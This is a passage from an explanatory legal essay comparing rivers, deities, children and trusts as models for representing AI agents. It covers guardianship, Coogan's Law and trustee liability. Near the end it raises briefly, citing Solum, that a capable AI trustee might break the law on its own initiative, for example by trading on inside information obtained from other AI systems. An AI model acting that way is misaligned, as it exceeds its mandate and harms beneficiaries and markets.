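On the day the New Zealand Act received royal assent, two judges in the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand did something similar with far less preparation. Mohd. Salim, a resident, had petitioned the court in 2014. According to InforMEA's summary of *Mohd Salim v. State of Uttarakhand & others* (2017), he complained that two state governments had failed to set up the management board for the Ganga, or Ganges, that a statute from 2000 required. The court had already ruled on mining and encroachment near the river in December 2016, but government parties did not comply, according to the legal organisation Natural Justice (2020).

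In *Mohd. Salim Vs. State of Uttarakhand and Ors* (2017), the High Court of Uttarakhand found that the Ganga and its tributary, the Yamuna, were losing their existence, and declared them legal persons. SCC Online reports that the court reasoned from the Supreme Court's recognition of Hindu idols as owners of property. According to the magazine Down To Earth, the court gave the rivers the status of minors. Their guardians were the director of Namami Gange, the national programme for cleaning up the Ganga, and Uttarakhand's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and advocate general (its chief lawyer).

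The state government appealed. It asked whether flood victims could sue the chief secretary for damages and whether the state would have to pay, HuffPost India (2017) reported. It also objected that both rivers flow through other states, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench. Uttarakhand's chief secretary would have little power to regulate a tannery hundreds of miles downstream in Uttar Pradesh.

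On 7 July 2017, less than four months after the ruling, the Supreme Court suspended it. Krishna (2017), in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?*, quotes the whole order: "In the meantime, the operation of the impugned order shall remain stayed." The Court gave no view there on whether a river can be a person or whether its guardians would owe damages.

### Would the guardian pay for a flood?

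The state's objection was far-fetched in one respect, because making a river a legal person does not make every flood a legal wrong. A family whose house washes away after exceptional rain would still have to show that somebody breached a duty to them. If an official had negligently opened a dam, the family might have a claim against the government whether or not the river was a legal person.

The High Court had given the rivers the status of a person without giving them a fund, and it had named guardians whose employers had plenty of money. A lawyer for flood victims would naturally try to reach that money, and could make two different claims. The first is that the chief secretary might be liable for his own carelessness, such as ignoring a warning about an embankment. The second is that he might have to pay what the river owed because he was its guardian, even if he had done nothing wrong.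 The second claim would deter people from taking the job, so the state had good reason to want it ruled out.

A legislature can protect guardians from personal liability, as New Zealand's Act does by giving honest guardians immunity and listing debts that stay with the previous owner. But if the guardian does not pay and the river has no money available, the victim bears the loss. To attract guardians and compensate victims, a legislature also has to provide a fund or insurance, which is roughly what Stone had in mind. Before accepting, anyone asked to serve as an AI agent's human representative would have reason to ask who would cover such losses.

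Flood liability also gives a guardian a bad incentive. If the chief secretary feared personal claims, he might favour high concrete embankments, which would protect him from lawsuits but damage the river. Even if he were honest, his interest in avoiding liability would then conflict with the river's interest.

### The Mar Menor

The Mar Menor is a shallow saltwater lagoon of 135 square kilometres on the coast of Murcia, in south-east Spain. It had deteriorated for decades despite several layers of legal protection, and in October 2019 more than 55,000 people marched for it. A citizens' initiative then took a bill to parliament. *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre* (2022), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, in October 2022, makes the lagoon and its drainage basin a legal person with rights to exist and evolve naturally, and to protection, conservation and restoration.

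Three bodies represent the lagoon. A Committee of Representatives has three members from the national government, three from the regional government and seven citizens. The members of a Monitoring Commission, called guardians, come from the local councils and from groups such as businesses, unions, farmers, fishers and environmentalists, and must have a record of defending the lagoon. Universities and research institutes choose a Scientific Committee of unpaid experts.

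The BOE's *Real Decreto 90/2025, de 11 de febrero* (2025) added detailed rules. The presidents of the three bodies act together as the lagoon's legal representative, and they can hire staff and sign contracts using the lagoon's own tax number. Decisions by the Committee of Representatives need a majority of its thirteen members, including at least four of the citizens and all three representatives of one government, so neither the six officials nor the seven citizens can pass a decision on their own. Neither government can block a decision by itself, but a proposal fails if one national official and one regional official both vote no, even if the other eleven members support it.

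The law lets any person or organisation go to court in the lagoon's name to defend it, without going through the committees. A claimant who wins can recover the full cost of the case, including lawyers and expert witnesses. The same sentence of the law exempts the claimant from court costs and from the deposits that courts may require before granting an urgent order. Read literally, the exemption seems to apply only to claimants who win, which would make little sense for a deposit payable at the start. However the exemption is read, a claimant who loses has no right to recover their own lawyers' fees.

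Fifty-two members of parliament from the right-wing party Vox challenged the law, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in *Sentencia 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024*. The challengers argued that the law degraded human dignity. The court answered that legal personality differs from human personality and that a dignified life depends on a healthy environment. It called the right to sue a kind of universal power of attorney. The court declined to predict whether the law would succeed, and held that legislators were free to choose this tool even though others might have been just as effective or ineffective.

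Five of the twelve judges dissented. They objected that the lagoon seemed to have rights but no obligations, and that the law never specified whether it was a public or private body. They asked whether farmers working lawfully under earlier rules were now violating the lagoon's right to evolve naturally. And because the law makes "governments and riverside inhabitants" responsible for restoring the lagoon, they thought it could be read as excusing the actual polluters. This last point is doubtful, since another article makes anyone who violates the lagoon's rights liable, including companies. However, the majority read that article as referring to liabilities that already exist in other laws, so it may add little.

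The lagoon's legal type affects which rules govern its contracts, its debts and lawsuits against it. The government's lawyer had told the court that the lagoon was obviously a public-law person, but the decree that followed placed its representative bodies under private law. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) concludes that the decree still does not identify the kind of legal person or the applicable civil rules. *La constitucionalidad del mar menor como persona jurídica* (2025), a critical study of the judgment, reports that the Council of State, which advises the Spanish government, had warned against issuing regulations before settling this question. A supplier owed money by the lagoon's guardians may therefore have to argue first about what kind of legal person it is suing.

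### Can officials guard a river against their own government?

Critics of guardianship by officials can point to Uttarakhand. The court responded to the governments' disobedience by making senior government officers the rivers' protectors. Two of the three worked for the state, which then asked the Supreme Court to strip the rivers of their new status. One of those two, the advocate general, was the state's chief lawyer and would have been on both sides of any lawsuit by a river against the state. In the Calcutta idol case, the Privy Council ordered a disinterested representative because of a milder conflict of interest.

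Choosing officials as guardians still has advantages. Unlike volunteers, they control inspectors, budgets and permits, and a court can enforce an order more easily against a named officer than against "the government". Naming an official may help if the main problem is that nobody in the administration feels responsible for a river. It helps much less if the government is causing the damage or saving money by letting it continue.

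The New Zealand and Spanish designs deal with this in different ways. At Whanganui, the government nominates one guardian and the iwi nominate the other, and neither side can remove a guardian alone. To protect the river from the guardians' own mistakes, the authority deciding on a permit must still consider a project's effects on the river even if Te Pou Tupua has consented to it in writing. Spain gives officials a large share of power in the main committee but lets anyone sue if the committee does nothing. This right resembles the worshipper's right to sue in the Kanpur case, except that the person suing does not have to show that the regular representative has failed.

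Spain's rule is probably the better protection against a captured guardian, but nobody has to vet the volunteer. A badly prepared claimant could lose a case in the lagoon's name and make the next case harder to win. Neither the law nor the decree covers what happens if a volunteer and the official representatives take opposite positions in court.

### Money, staff and results

The other common criticism is that rights change little without money or staff. Of the three waters, the Whanganui is the best equipped. Besides its fund, it has administrative help from the iwi's trust and can request technical advice from government departments. The Mar Menor's bodies depend on grants, donations and whatever they can earn. The decree guarantees them no annual sum, and their members are unpaid. Unpaid service may attract committed people, but a retired professor can give far more time than a working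 fisherman.

Delay has also been a problem. The Spanish law called for the Monitoring Commission to be in place within three months of publication, but the government didn't issue the decree on how the bodies should work until more than two years later. The Commission is due to select the citizens on the main committee, three in 2026 and four in 2027. Until it does, the campaigners behind the original initiative fill those seats. The dissenting judges complained that this treated public office as the campaigners' property. The arrangement did at least give the lagoon representatives who cared about it while the permanent system was being built.

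The guardians' early work at Whanganui was modest. Gerrard Albert, who chaired the iwi's trust, told the NZ Herald that the law's first tests were the removal of powerlines across the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge. Both needed the guardians' attention. This is evidence that people planning work on the river had begun to deal with the guardians, where before they had no one to ask, but not that the water was cleaner or fish more plentiful. In the Mar Menor, *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor* (Plaza Martín, 2025) compares the ecological crisis to the Hydra, the mythical monster whose heads grew back, because the crisis has returned after each attempt to end it.

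Defenders can reply that some rights work by changing what other people must do, at little cost to the guardian. Under the New Zealand Act, as it stood in July 2026, officials making certain decisions that affect the river must recognise and provide for its status, and any written decision must explain how they did so. In Spain, an official act that violates the lagoon's rights is invalid, and a single resident with a lawyer can ask a court to strike it down. Existing authorities apply such rules with their own staff and budgets. But somebody still has to read the permit applications and object to the bad ones in time, and a guardian with no paid staff will miss some.

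## Children, their property and their guardians

Indian judges borrowed from the law on children when they compared a shebait to the manager of an infant heir's estate, and again when they gave the Ganga and Yamuna rivers the legal status of minors. But a child, unlike a river, can spend money, sign documents and lie about her age, so the law has to decide what happens when she acts without her guardian. This makes a child a closer comparison for an AI agent than a deity or a river.

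### Parents, guardians and next friends

Parents decide where a child lives and goes to school, but parenthood alone does not give them control over property the child owns. If a grandmother leaves $300,000 to a seven-year-old, a court may appoint a guardian of the property, who need not be a parent. *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a similar division for incapacitated adults. A guardian of the estate, also called a conservator, manages the ward's money, while a guardian of the person makes the other decisions for the ward, as the person under guardianship is called. One individual can hold both roles.

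A child who needs to sue usually does so through a next friend. A court can appoint a guardian ad litem to represent the child for a limited time or in a single case, and this work may include investigating the child's regular guardian. Neither representative has general control of the child's money by virtue of the role.

One adult can fill every role. This is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when the child needs to sue that adult.

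### Who loses when a child makes a contract

In most common-law countries, a child's contract is usually voidable, meaning the child can cancel it but the adult cannot. A sixteen-year-old who buys a motorbike on credit can hold the dealer to the sale or cancel it. The main exception is for necessaries, such as food, clothing and lodging suited to the child's circumstances, for which the child must pay a reasonable price. Without that exception, shops would have good reason to refuse credit to a child who needed a winter coat. *Minor's Capacity to Sue for Breach of Promise of Marriage* (1961) notes, however, that some children's contracts were void from the start under English law.

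Indian law treats all contracts made by minors as void because of a case about a loan in Calcutta. In July 1895 Dharmodas Ghose, who was legally a minor until he turned 21 that September, mortgaged some houses to the moneylender Brahmo Dutt as security for 20,000 rupees. Dutt was away, so his attorney handled the loan. Five days before the signing, a lawyer for Ghose's mother and court-appointed guardian warned the attorney that Ghose was under age. The attorney still had Ghose sign a declaration that he had come of age in June. In September his mother sued as his next friend to cancel the mortgage.

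In *Mohori Bibee and Ors. Vs. Dharmodas Ghose* (1903), the Privy Council held that the Indian Contract Act allows only competent people to make contracts, so a minor's agreement is not a contract. Dutt, the lender, could not plead ignorance, because his attorney's knowledge counted as his own, and he could not rely on a declaration that the attorney knew to be false. He also wanted back the 10,500 rupees he had reportedly paid out, but the Act's rules on returning benefits applied only to agreements between competent parties. The courts could separately order compensation at their discretion, but saw no reason to do so for someone who had lent knowing the borrower's age. Dutt died before the final hearing, and his executors lost the appeal and had to pay its costs.

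The judges left open whether a child who deceives an honest lender can still escape liability. They did explain that in India, a supplier of necessaries can claim reimbursement from the child's property but has no personal claim against the child. The supplier therefore gets nothing if the child has no property.

The Privy Council drew on an English case in which a young woman had borrowed from a building society to buy land and finish some buildings on it. She had the mortgage declared void when she turned 21. The society kept a claim on the land for the part of the price it had paid to the seller, but could not recover the money it had lent for the building work. In both situations, the most a creditor can get is a claim on an asset.

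A void contract can also disadvantage the child, because in principle she cannot enforce it either. A voidable contract protects her and lets her keep a good bargain. Neither rule would suit an AI agent, because both make the adult bear the loss so that a child does not begin adult life in debt, and that reason does not apply to software. If a user could cancel his AI agent's purchases because the agent lacked capacity, the rule would protect the user at the merchant's expense.

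### When a guardian or parent has to pay

In many American states, a guardian who properly hires a roofer for the child's house is not personally liable for the bill if she states in the contract that she is acting as guardian and identifies the child's estate. The roofer has to claim against the estate. If she signs in her own name and doesn't mention the child, he can claim against her, much as a third party can enforce a contract against an agent who hides his principal. Older common law generally made the guardian personally liable unless the contract excluded this, and she then had to recover the money from the estate.

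Children can be liable for the harm they do, although suing a ten-year-old is seldom worth the cost. At common law, parents are not liable for a child's wrong just because they are the parents, but a father who leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach is liable for his own carelessness. Many American states also make parents pay for deliberate damage by their children, usually up to a fixed limit. French law can hold parents liable even if they supervised the child carefully. Legislators have the same choice for the user or developer of an AI agent, and only liability without fault covers accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

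### Controls on a guardian with money

A court that appoints a guardian of property normally requires an inventory of everything the child owns at the start. The guardian then files accounts, often annually, showing what came in and what went out. The court needs both documents to tell whether anything is missing. If the inventory omits a ring from the child's grandmother, later accounts won't show that it is gone.

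A guardian can also invent the figures. *Modernizing Conservatorship Guide* (2021) describes an audit as a check of the guardian's accounts against outside documents such as bank statements and invoices. Many courts file accounts without checking them this way.

A bond protects the ward when the checks fail. A bonding company promises to cover losses from the guardian's misconduct up to a fixed amount, and can then seek repayment from the guardian. The premium usually comes out of the ward's money, so judges sometimes waive the bond for a relative they trust.

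Major transactions, such as selling the child's house or settling her injury claim, also commonly need a judge's approval. An insurer may offer a quick, low settlement, and a parent with unpaid bills may be tempted to take it. The judge must consider whether the sum is fair to the child, who will have to live on it.

### Jackie Coogan's earnings

Jackie Coogan became famous at six as Charlie Chaplin's co-star in *The Kid* (1921). According to American Heritage, his parents asked a Los Angeles court in June 1922 to approve their guardianship of his fortune, and his mother, Lillian, posted a $100,000 bond. Six months later, four days before he was due a $500,000 cheque, his parents asked the court to dismiss the petition.

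Coogan turned 21 in October 1935. Time's *Cinema* reports that he had been living on an allowance of $6.25 a week and received $1,000 the day before his birthday. When he asked about the rest, his mother told him he didn't have a cent. He sued her and his stepfather in 1938, claiming to have earned more than $4 million, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. The Waikato Times' *Film Star's Estate* (1938) reports that the defendants put his earnings at less than half of what he was suing for and said the money legally belonged to his mother. About $250,000 remained by the time of the settlement, according to TCM's *Jackie Coogan*. Coogan's own figure for what he recovered was $35,000, according to the Wisconsin State Law Library's *The Coogan Act* (2018), though writers often repeat a figure of $126,000.

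Coogan's mother had some legal basis for her defence. California's general rule, given in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), still entitles parents to a child's earnings, although it now excludes pay from entertainment contracts. A guardian's duties cover only what belongs to the ward, so if the wages belonged to his parents, Coogan had little for a guardian to protect.

The California law that followed in 1939, the Coogan Act, required judges who approved a child's contract to put part of the net earnings, up to half, in trust. Studios also benefited from court approval, because a child cannot cancel an approved contract on grounds of age, according to *CA Family Code*. But the judge chose the amount, and the rule did not cover contracts that never went to court.

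### Fifteen per cent of gross pay

The current version of Coogan's Law, reproduced by FindLaw, applies whether or not a court approves the contract. The employer, not the parent, must set aside 15 per cent of the child's gross pay and send it to a trust account within 15 business days of receiving the necessary papers. Extras are exempt. A parent is normally the trustee and must prepare annual accounts. However, Nixon Peabody's *How Coogan's Law and the Child Content Creator Rights Act affect young* (2024) explains that neither parent nor child can withdraw the money without a court's permission until the child turns 18. In December 2024 New York, Illinois, Louisiana and New Mexico also required blocked accounts for child performers.

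Suppose a twelve-year-old earns $200,000 from a film. The employer puts $30,000 in the trust and pays out $170,000. From that, the parents must pay tax on the whole $200,000, along with any agents and lawyers. If those bills come to $80,000, they are left with $90,000. They owe fiduciary duties over that money, but no bank prevents them from spending it. Under the 1939 law, a judge could have protected anywhere from almost nothing to $60,000 of the same earnings.

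The present rule sets aside less money than a generous judge might have, but it depends much less on the parents' honesty. If they don't supply the trust papers within 180 days, the employer sends the $30,000 to The Actors' Fund of America, a charity, which holds it for the child. After making the deposit, the employer has no further duty to monitor the account.

### Children in their parents' videos

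When a family films its own children for YouTube, there is no studio to hold back 15 per cent of the children's earnings. Illinois passed the first American law for such children, which took effect in July 2024 and covers those under 16, according to ABC News' *Parents will have to set aside some earnings for child influencers* (2024). California followed with *Senate Bill No. 764* (2024), which covers everyone under 18. It applies in any month when the child features in at least 30 per cent of the family's paid content and the family earns at least $1,250 from content that also meets a test based on views.

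The parents calculate the deposit by multiplying the child's share of the minutes by the earnings from videos that feature her, and then by 0.65. If she appears in 40 of 100 paid minutes and those videos earn $10,000, they must put $2,600 in trust. With the same share of minutes, earnings of $200,000 would require a deposit of $52,000, compared with the film actor's $30,000.

The formula is generous, but the parents count the minutes, keep the records and make the payment. They must describe the trust account under penalty of perjury, and the child can demand the records and sue for damages. A nine-year-old is unlikely to do either, especially against the adults she lives with. The Coogan rule is safer in this respect because an employer outside the family handles the money first.

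On 30 September 2026, California added a law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1247* (2026), that lets a person who has turned 18 require a parent to delete paid videos showing that person as a child, or edit the person out of them, within ten business days. A parent who refuses can owe $3,000 for each day of delay.

### Coming of age

Guardianship of a child's property ends at 18 in most places. The young adult then takes over the property, can ask the guardian to account for it, and can usually confirm or cancel a voidable contract. The California trusts release their money on proof of age. A guardian who has been stealing from a fifteen-year-old therefore knows that the child, who has a strong interest in the missing money, will be able to ask about it within three years.

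Deities and AI agents never come of age, so their representatives' job has no natural end. A newer model may negotiate better than most adults, but improving does not give it legal capacity. Guardians of adults who lose capacity through dementia often have no natural end to their job either, and they provide a better test of the controls on representatives than parents do.

### Guardians who took the money

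In 2010 GAO examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 incapacitated people, many of them elderly. It chose only closed cases that had produced a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability in the previous 15 years. It also concentrated on professional guardians, agencies with several wards and large losses. The sample shows how the controls failed when theft occurred, but it can't be used to estimate how common theft is.

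Courts screened guardians poorly in six of the 20 cases GAO examined and supervised them poorly in 12. A Missouri court put a taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery in charge of an 87-year-old man's money, and he took more than $640,000. In Colorado, a conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years, and court examiners told the victim's family that they lacked the time and knowledge to deal with it. GAO's investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under two false identities, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number. In all four states, they were certified or met the requirements.

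Court orders to repay the money often recovered little. The Missouri guardian had paid nothing by February 2010. A Colorado accountant who owed more than $2.5 million had paid $4,366. The victims of a lawyer's secretary in Washington, D.C., did recover most of their money. The secretary had disappeared with it, but bonding companies covered all except $27,000 of the $97,000 that the court ordered repaid.

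Nobody has since established how often guardians steal. In November 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the national extent of abuse was still unknown, according to Gurnon's *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard*. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs estimates from selected states' records that there are about 1.3 million adult guardianships.

In January 2026 federal prosecutors in Detroit announced charges against four people, including a sitting judge and the owner of an agency that had been guardian or conservator in more than 1,000 cases. Their press release, *Sitting Judge and Three Others Charged with Scheme to Steal Hundreds of* (2026), alleges that three of the four took about $203,000 from one ward's legal settlement. The charges are unproved. The probate court that supervised the guardianships, which is not the charged judge's court, had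 alerted the investigators.

Texas has better evidence on everyday supervision, although most of it comes from counties that had done badly in earlier checks. State reviewers returned to 22 of the worst in the 2025 fiscal year. Texas Courts' *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report* shows that 40 per cent of cases there lacked annual accounts and 41 per cent lacked an inventory. The reviewers also found that 446 of the wards had died. Even so, average compliance scores had improved by 11 per cent since the first reviews.

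Many guardians are relatives with little training who may not know what to file, so a missing account does not prove theft. But a judge without an inventory or accounts has no good way to tell whether a guardian is disorganised or dishonest. Judges had also waived the bond in 11 per cent of the cases in those counties. If a guardian in one of those cases steals and spends the money, the ward has no bonding company to claim against.

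## Trusts, where the trustee owns and answers

Unlike a guardian, who manages property that belongs to the child, a trustee owns the property but must use it for somebody else's benefit. If a grandfather gives £130,000 of shares to a family friend to hold on trust for his granddaughter, he is the settlor, the friend is the trustee and the girl is the beneficiary. The friend's name is on the share register. She signs the contracts, and anyone with a complaint about those contracts has to sue her.

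The fund is not a legal person. In *Investec v Glenalla* (2018), a dispute over a Jersey trust, the Privy Council summarised the English rules. Only the trustees can take on rights and debts for a trust. They are not the beneficiaries' agents, because they must act independently. The judges quoted an earlier English appeal judgment about the bronze Shiva from Pathur, in which one judge described the difficulty of letting a temple sue when it was on one view "little more than a pile of stones". A trust avoids that difficulty because the trustee is a human being or a company.

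The settlor normally chooses the first trustee, and the trust document can give someone the power to replace her. A replacement can investigate her predecessor. The Jersey trust changed trustees in July 2010, and the new trustee, a Swiss company, accused the old ones of gross negligence. The trial judge rejected the accusation, but the new trustee had the right to make it. The deity in Kanpur had nobody in that position until a worshipper stepped in.

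### A £100,000 contract and a £60,000 fund

Suppose the friend hires a builder for £100,000 to repair a cottage that the girl owns. The shares then fall, and when the bill arrives the fund holds only £60,000.

Suppose a trustee owes a builder £100,000 under a contract she signed for the trust, and the trust fund holds only £60,000. In English law, the builder can claim the whole £100,000 from her, and her own savings and house are at risk. Signing "as trustee" does not protect her, even if the builder knew about the trust. The contract has to exclude her personal liability, and courts have accepted the words "as trustee only" as doing this. If she incurred the debt properly, she has a right of reimbursement, usually called an indemnity, and can take the £60,000 from the fund. She must find the other £40,000 herself.

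If the trustee is bankrupt, the builder cannot seize the trust fund, because he has no claim of his own against it. He can take over her right to be reimbursed from the fund and collect £60,000 that way, but he gets no better right than she had. If she had no good reason to order the work, she has no right to reimbursement, and he cannot collect from the fund either.

A breach of duty that has nothing to do with the builder can also reduce what he gets. Suppose the trustee had earlier lost £70,000 of the fund on an investment that the trust prohibited. She must make good that loss, so her £100,000 claim on the fund falls to £30,000, and the builder can collect no more than that from the fund. The Privy Council acknowledged that this can be hard on a creditor, who usually knows nothing about the accounts between trustee and beneficiary. It suggested that creditors protect themselves in advance,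 for instance by taking security over the trust's assets or a personal guarantee from the main beneficiary.

American law often has a different default. The West Virginia Legislature's *Limitation on personal liability of trustee* contains the standard wording of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many states have adopted. A trustee who properly makes a contract for the trust, and discloses in it that she is acting as trustee, is not personally liable unless the contract says otherwise. The Vermont version, in FindLaw's *Limitation on personal liability of trustee*, lets the creditor sue her in her capacity as trustee whether or not she is personally liable. The creditor can then recover the £60,000 in the fund but loses the remaining £40,000.

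*Trustees can't face individual liability for alleged breach* (2026) describes how a Massachusetts court applied this rule. A trust sold a property for $1.61 million in 2021 without notifying the plaintiffs or paying their fees. The trial judge held the trustees personally liable. The appeal judges agreed there was a breach of contract but held that the state's trust code protected the trustees' own money.

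Jersey's legislators chose a third arrangement, in which a creditor who knows he is dealing with a trustee can claim only against the trust property, not the trustee's own assets. The Privy Council held that the creditor still has no direct claim on that property and must rely on the trustee's right to be reimbursed from it. The judges thought legislators who wanted to promote Jersey's trust industry were unlikely to have protected trustees at the beneficiaries' expense.

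The table shows what the builder would recover in each situation, leaving aside any share he might get in the trustee's own bankruptcy.

| Situation | From the fund | From the trustee | Builder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, proper contract, trustee can pay | £60,000 | £40,000 | None |
| England, proper contract, trustee has no money | £60,000 | None | £40,000 |
| England, improper contract, trustee can pay | None | £100,000 | None |
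| England, improper contract, trustee has no money | None | None | £100,000 |
| Uniform Trust Code, proper contract, trusteeship disclosed | £60,000 | None | £40,000 |
| Jersey, improper contract, builder knew of the trust | None | None | £100,000 |

The American rule is reasonable for a builder, who can ask about the fund before he starts work. It would be harsher on a passer-by hit by a falling roof tile, who never agreed to deal with a trust. The code makes a trustee personally liable for such accidents only if she was at fault, so an injured person may also be limited to what the fund contains.

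Sometimes the beneficiary has to cover the shortfall. Campbell, in a submission to the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, discusses a rule that Lord Lindley stated in a case about shares. An adult entitled to the benefit of shares must personally reimburse the registered holder if the company demands more money on them, unless they have agreed otherwise. Campbell asks whether Lindley stated the rule too broadly. If it covered all trust debts, a sole adult beneficiary could owe the trustee the missing £40,000, though the granddaughter would not be liable while she was a child.

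A trustee keeps the right of reimbursement after leaving office. Serle Court's *Privy Council hands down judgment in the Re ZII Trust/Investec2 appeals* reports that the judges treated this right as a property interest in the fund, and held by four to three that successive trustees share any shortfall in proportion to their claims. If two trustees were owed £60,000 and £40,000 and the fund held £50,000, they would receive £30,000 and £20,000.

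### Why an honest trustee may have to give up a profit

A trustee legally owns the trust property, so she could easily treat it as her own. Judges have responded with two strict rules, which also apply to company directors and other fiduciaries. A fiduciary must avoid situations in which her interest may conflict with her duty, and she must not make an unauthorised profit from her position.

The classic case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market near London for a child. When the lease was about to expire, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor ordered him to transfer it to the child and hand over the profits. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be the only person who could not have the lease. But if trustees could keep leases that landlords had refused to renew for the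 beneficiary, they would have less reason to persuade landlords to renew them.

*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is a harder case because the trust gained from what the defendants did. Tom Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a textile company. He and one of the beneficiaries thought the company was badly run and, while acting for the trust, learned a good deal about its factories and other property. The trustees had no power to buy more shares in the company, so the two men bought a majority with their own money and reorganised the business. They made about £75,000, and the trust's shares gained about £47,000 in value.

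Another beneficiary sued, and the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the men had to give up their profit. As LawProf's *Boardman v Phipps [1967] 2 AC 46* explains, it made no difference that the trust could not have made the profit itself. They could have kept the money only with the informed consent of those they were acting for. Boardman had written to the beneficiaries but had not told them enough. The court did allow the two men payment for their work and skill.

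Critics have long complained that the rule punishes honest people who do the beneficiaries a favour. Three businessmen made a version of this argument in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), although they were not honest volunteers like Boardman. According to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), they had taken for themselves a business opportunity they were supposed to pursue for their principal, and had made about $170 million. The trial court let them keep 25 per cent, about $42.5 million, as an allowance for their work and ordered them to pay over the remaining $127.5 million or so.

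In *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), the appellants asked the UK Supreme Court to let fiduciaries keep any profit they could have made without a breach of duty. All seven judges refused. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, said the rule against keeping such profits exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation. The deterrent would be weaker if a disloyal fiduciary could hope to persuade a judge that he would have made the money anyway. Briggs thought the allowance courts can make for a fiduciary's work already keeps the rule from being too harsh. According to Macfarlanes' *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits*, he even welcomed uncertainty about the size of the allowance, because a fiduciary who cannot predict what he will keep has less reason to take the risk.

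The majority's reply is strong where the fiduciary could have asked for consent first. Boardman could have given the beneficiaries full details and waited for an answer, and he lost his profit because he did not. But the child in *Keech* was too young to consent, and a deity or a river can never do so. In such cases, an honest representative who sees a deal that would help both sides needs permission from a judge or some other independent person. The rule is also much stricter than the treatment of shebaits, the managers of Indian temples, some of whom have a recognised personal interest in the income.

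### Trusts for a purpose, and who can complain

A beneficiary or her next friend can sue a trustee who steals from her. But if a settlor leaves £60,000 to keep a steam engine running, nobody owns the benefit and the engine cannot sue. English judges therefore refuse to uphold most private trusts for a purpose. Charities are the main exception, because the attorney general can enforce their purposes on the public's behalf.

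Other legislators have allowed private purpose trusts and provided for someone to enforce them in place of a beneficiary. Jersey requires such a trust to have an enforcer, who makes sure the trustee carries out the purpose. Scotland's *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* lets the settlor appoint a similar person, called a supervisor, but does not require it. The supervisor owes fiduciary duties and a duty of care, and cannot also be a trustee of the same trust. If a trustee misuses the money, the supervisor has the same remedies a beneficiary would have. These provisions were not in force in September 2026, although the *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) record the Scottish Law Commission's view that people could already create private purpose trusts.

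A trust with an enforcer is an alternative to making the steam engine a legal person. The trustee owns the money, and the enforcer can take her to court if she spends it on herself. Indian courts protected a donor's religious purpose by treating the deity as the owner, and then had to decide who could sue when the manager failed in his duties. In a trust with an enforcer, the settlor decides who can sue when the trust is set up.

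The weak point is the choice of enforcer, since a settlor may appoint a friend of the trustee or someone who stops caring after five years. Under the Scottish Act, anyone with an interest in the purpose can also ask a court to order the trustee to carry it out. A railway enthusiast who had volunteered on the engine might qualify, though a judge would have to decide how much interest is enough.

### Could an AI agent be a trustee?

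*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) describes a hypothetical shift from human to AI trustees in three stages. First, a program helps a human trustee with investments and payments. Once the program invests better than people do, settlors instruct trustees to follow its advice, and one person can nominally run thousands of trusts. Finally, a settlor leaves out the human trustee, perhaps to save the trustee's fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

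One of the two main objections Solum considered was that a program might lack judgment. Suppose a trustee is instructed to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. A sensible person would stop after the revolution, but a program might keep buying and treat the low prices as a bargain. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a widow who needs income now and children who will inherit the capital, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. This objection is much weaker now than it was in 1992. A current AI model would have little trouble recognizing that a revolution had happened, and human trustees often handle lawsuits badly too.

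The other objection was that a program cannot compensate anyone or go to prison. Solum replied that it might buy insurance, possibly more cheaply than a human could. He accepted that insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing, but thought the simple system he had in mind would not need to be deterred because it would be incapable of theft. He conceded in a footnote that a more intelligent system might break the law on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information obtained from other AI systems. The two objections are therefore hard to answer together, because an AI agent flexible enough to cope with a revolution is also flexible enough to do things its designers never intended.

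Under current law the answer is simpler. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), posted in October on the blog that Solum now runs, gives the abstract of a paper by Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland. He argues that because AI systems have no legal personality, they cannot give legal assent, hold property, take on fiduciary duties or act as trustees. (He also examines who is liable when someone hijacks an AI system, which is a question for the law of negligence and product liability.)

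McCullagh's conclusion follows from what a trustee does. If the program cannot own the £60,000, it has nothing to hold on trust, and the builder has nobody to sue for the £100,000. Even Solum's insurance needs a legal person to take out the policy. If a will named an AI agent as trustee, a court would probably appoint a human or a company instead, since judges do not normally let a trust fail for lack of a trustee. But this argument rests on present law, so it doesn't settle whether legislators should change it. Solum was asking that question, and he pointed out that companies already serve as trustees without being human.

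An AI agent can still do much of a trustee's daily work. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, argues in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent program, has several trustee-like features. A user can tell it to manage an inbox for a week or negotiate a contract with a supplier. It then activates itself on a timer, checks its objectives and acts, often while the user is asleep. Ma compares this to a trustee's continuing authority and discretion. But he notes that nobody can sue OpenClaw, that it holds no legal title, and that its "fiduciary duty" is only an instruction in its prompt.

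The comparison is a useful warning about how much people are delegating, but it is legally imprecise. Ma calls a trustee a special class of agent, whereas the Privy Council held that trustees are not the beneficiaries' agents. An OpenClaw user can change the instructions or switch the program off, while the granddaughter cannot tell her trustee which shares to sell. OpenClaw is more like an assistant with a very broad brief.

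### Putting the duty of loyalty on the firm

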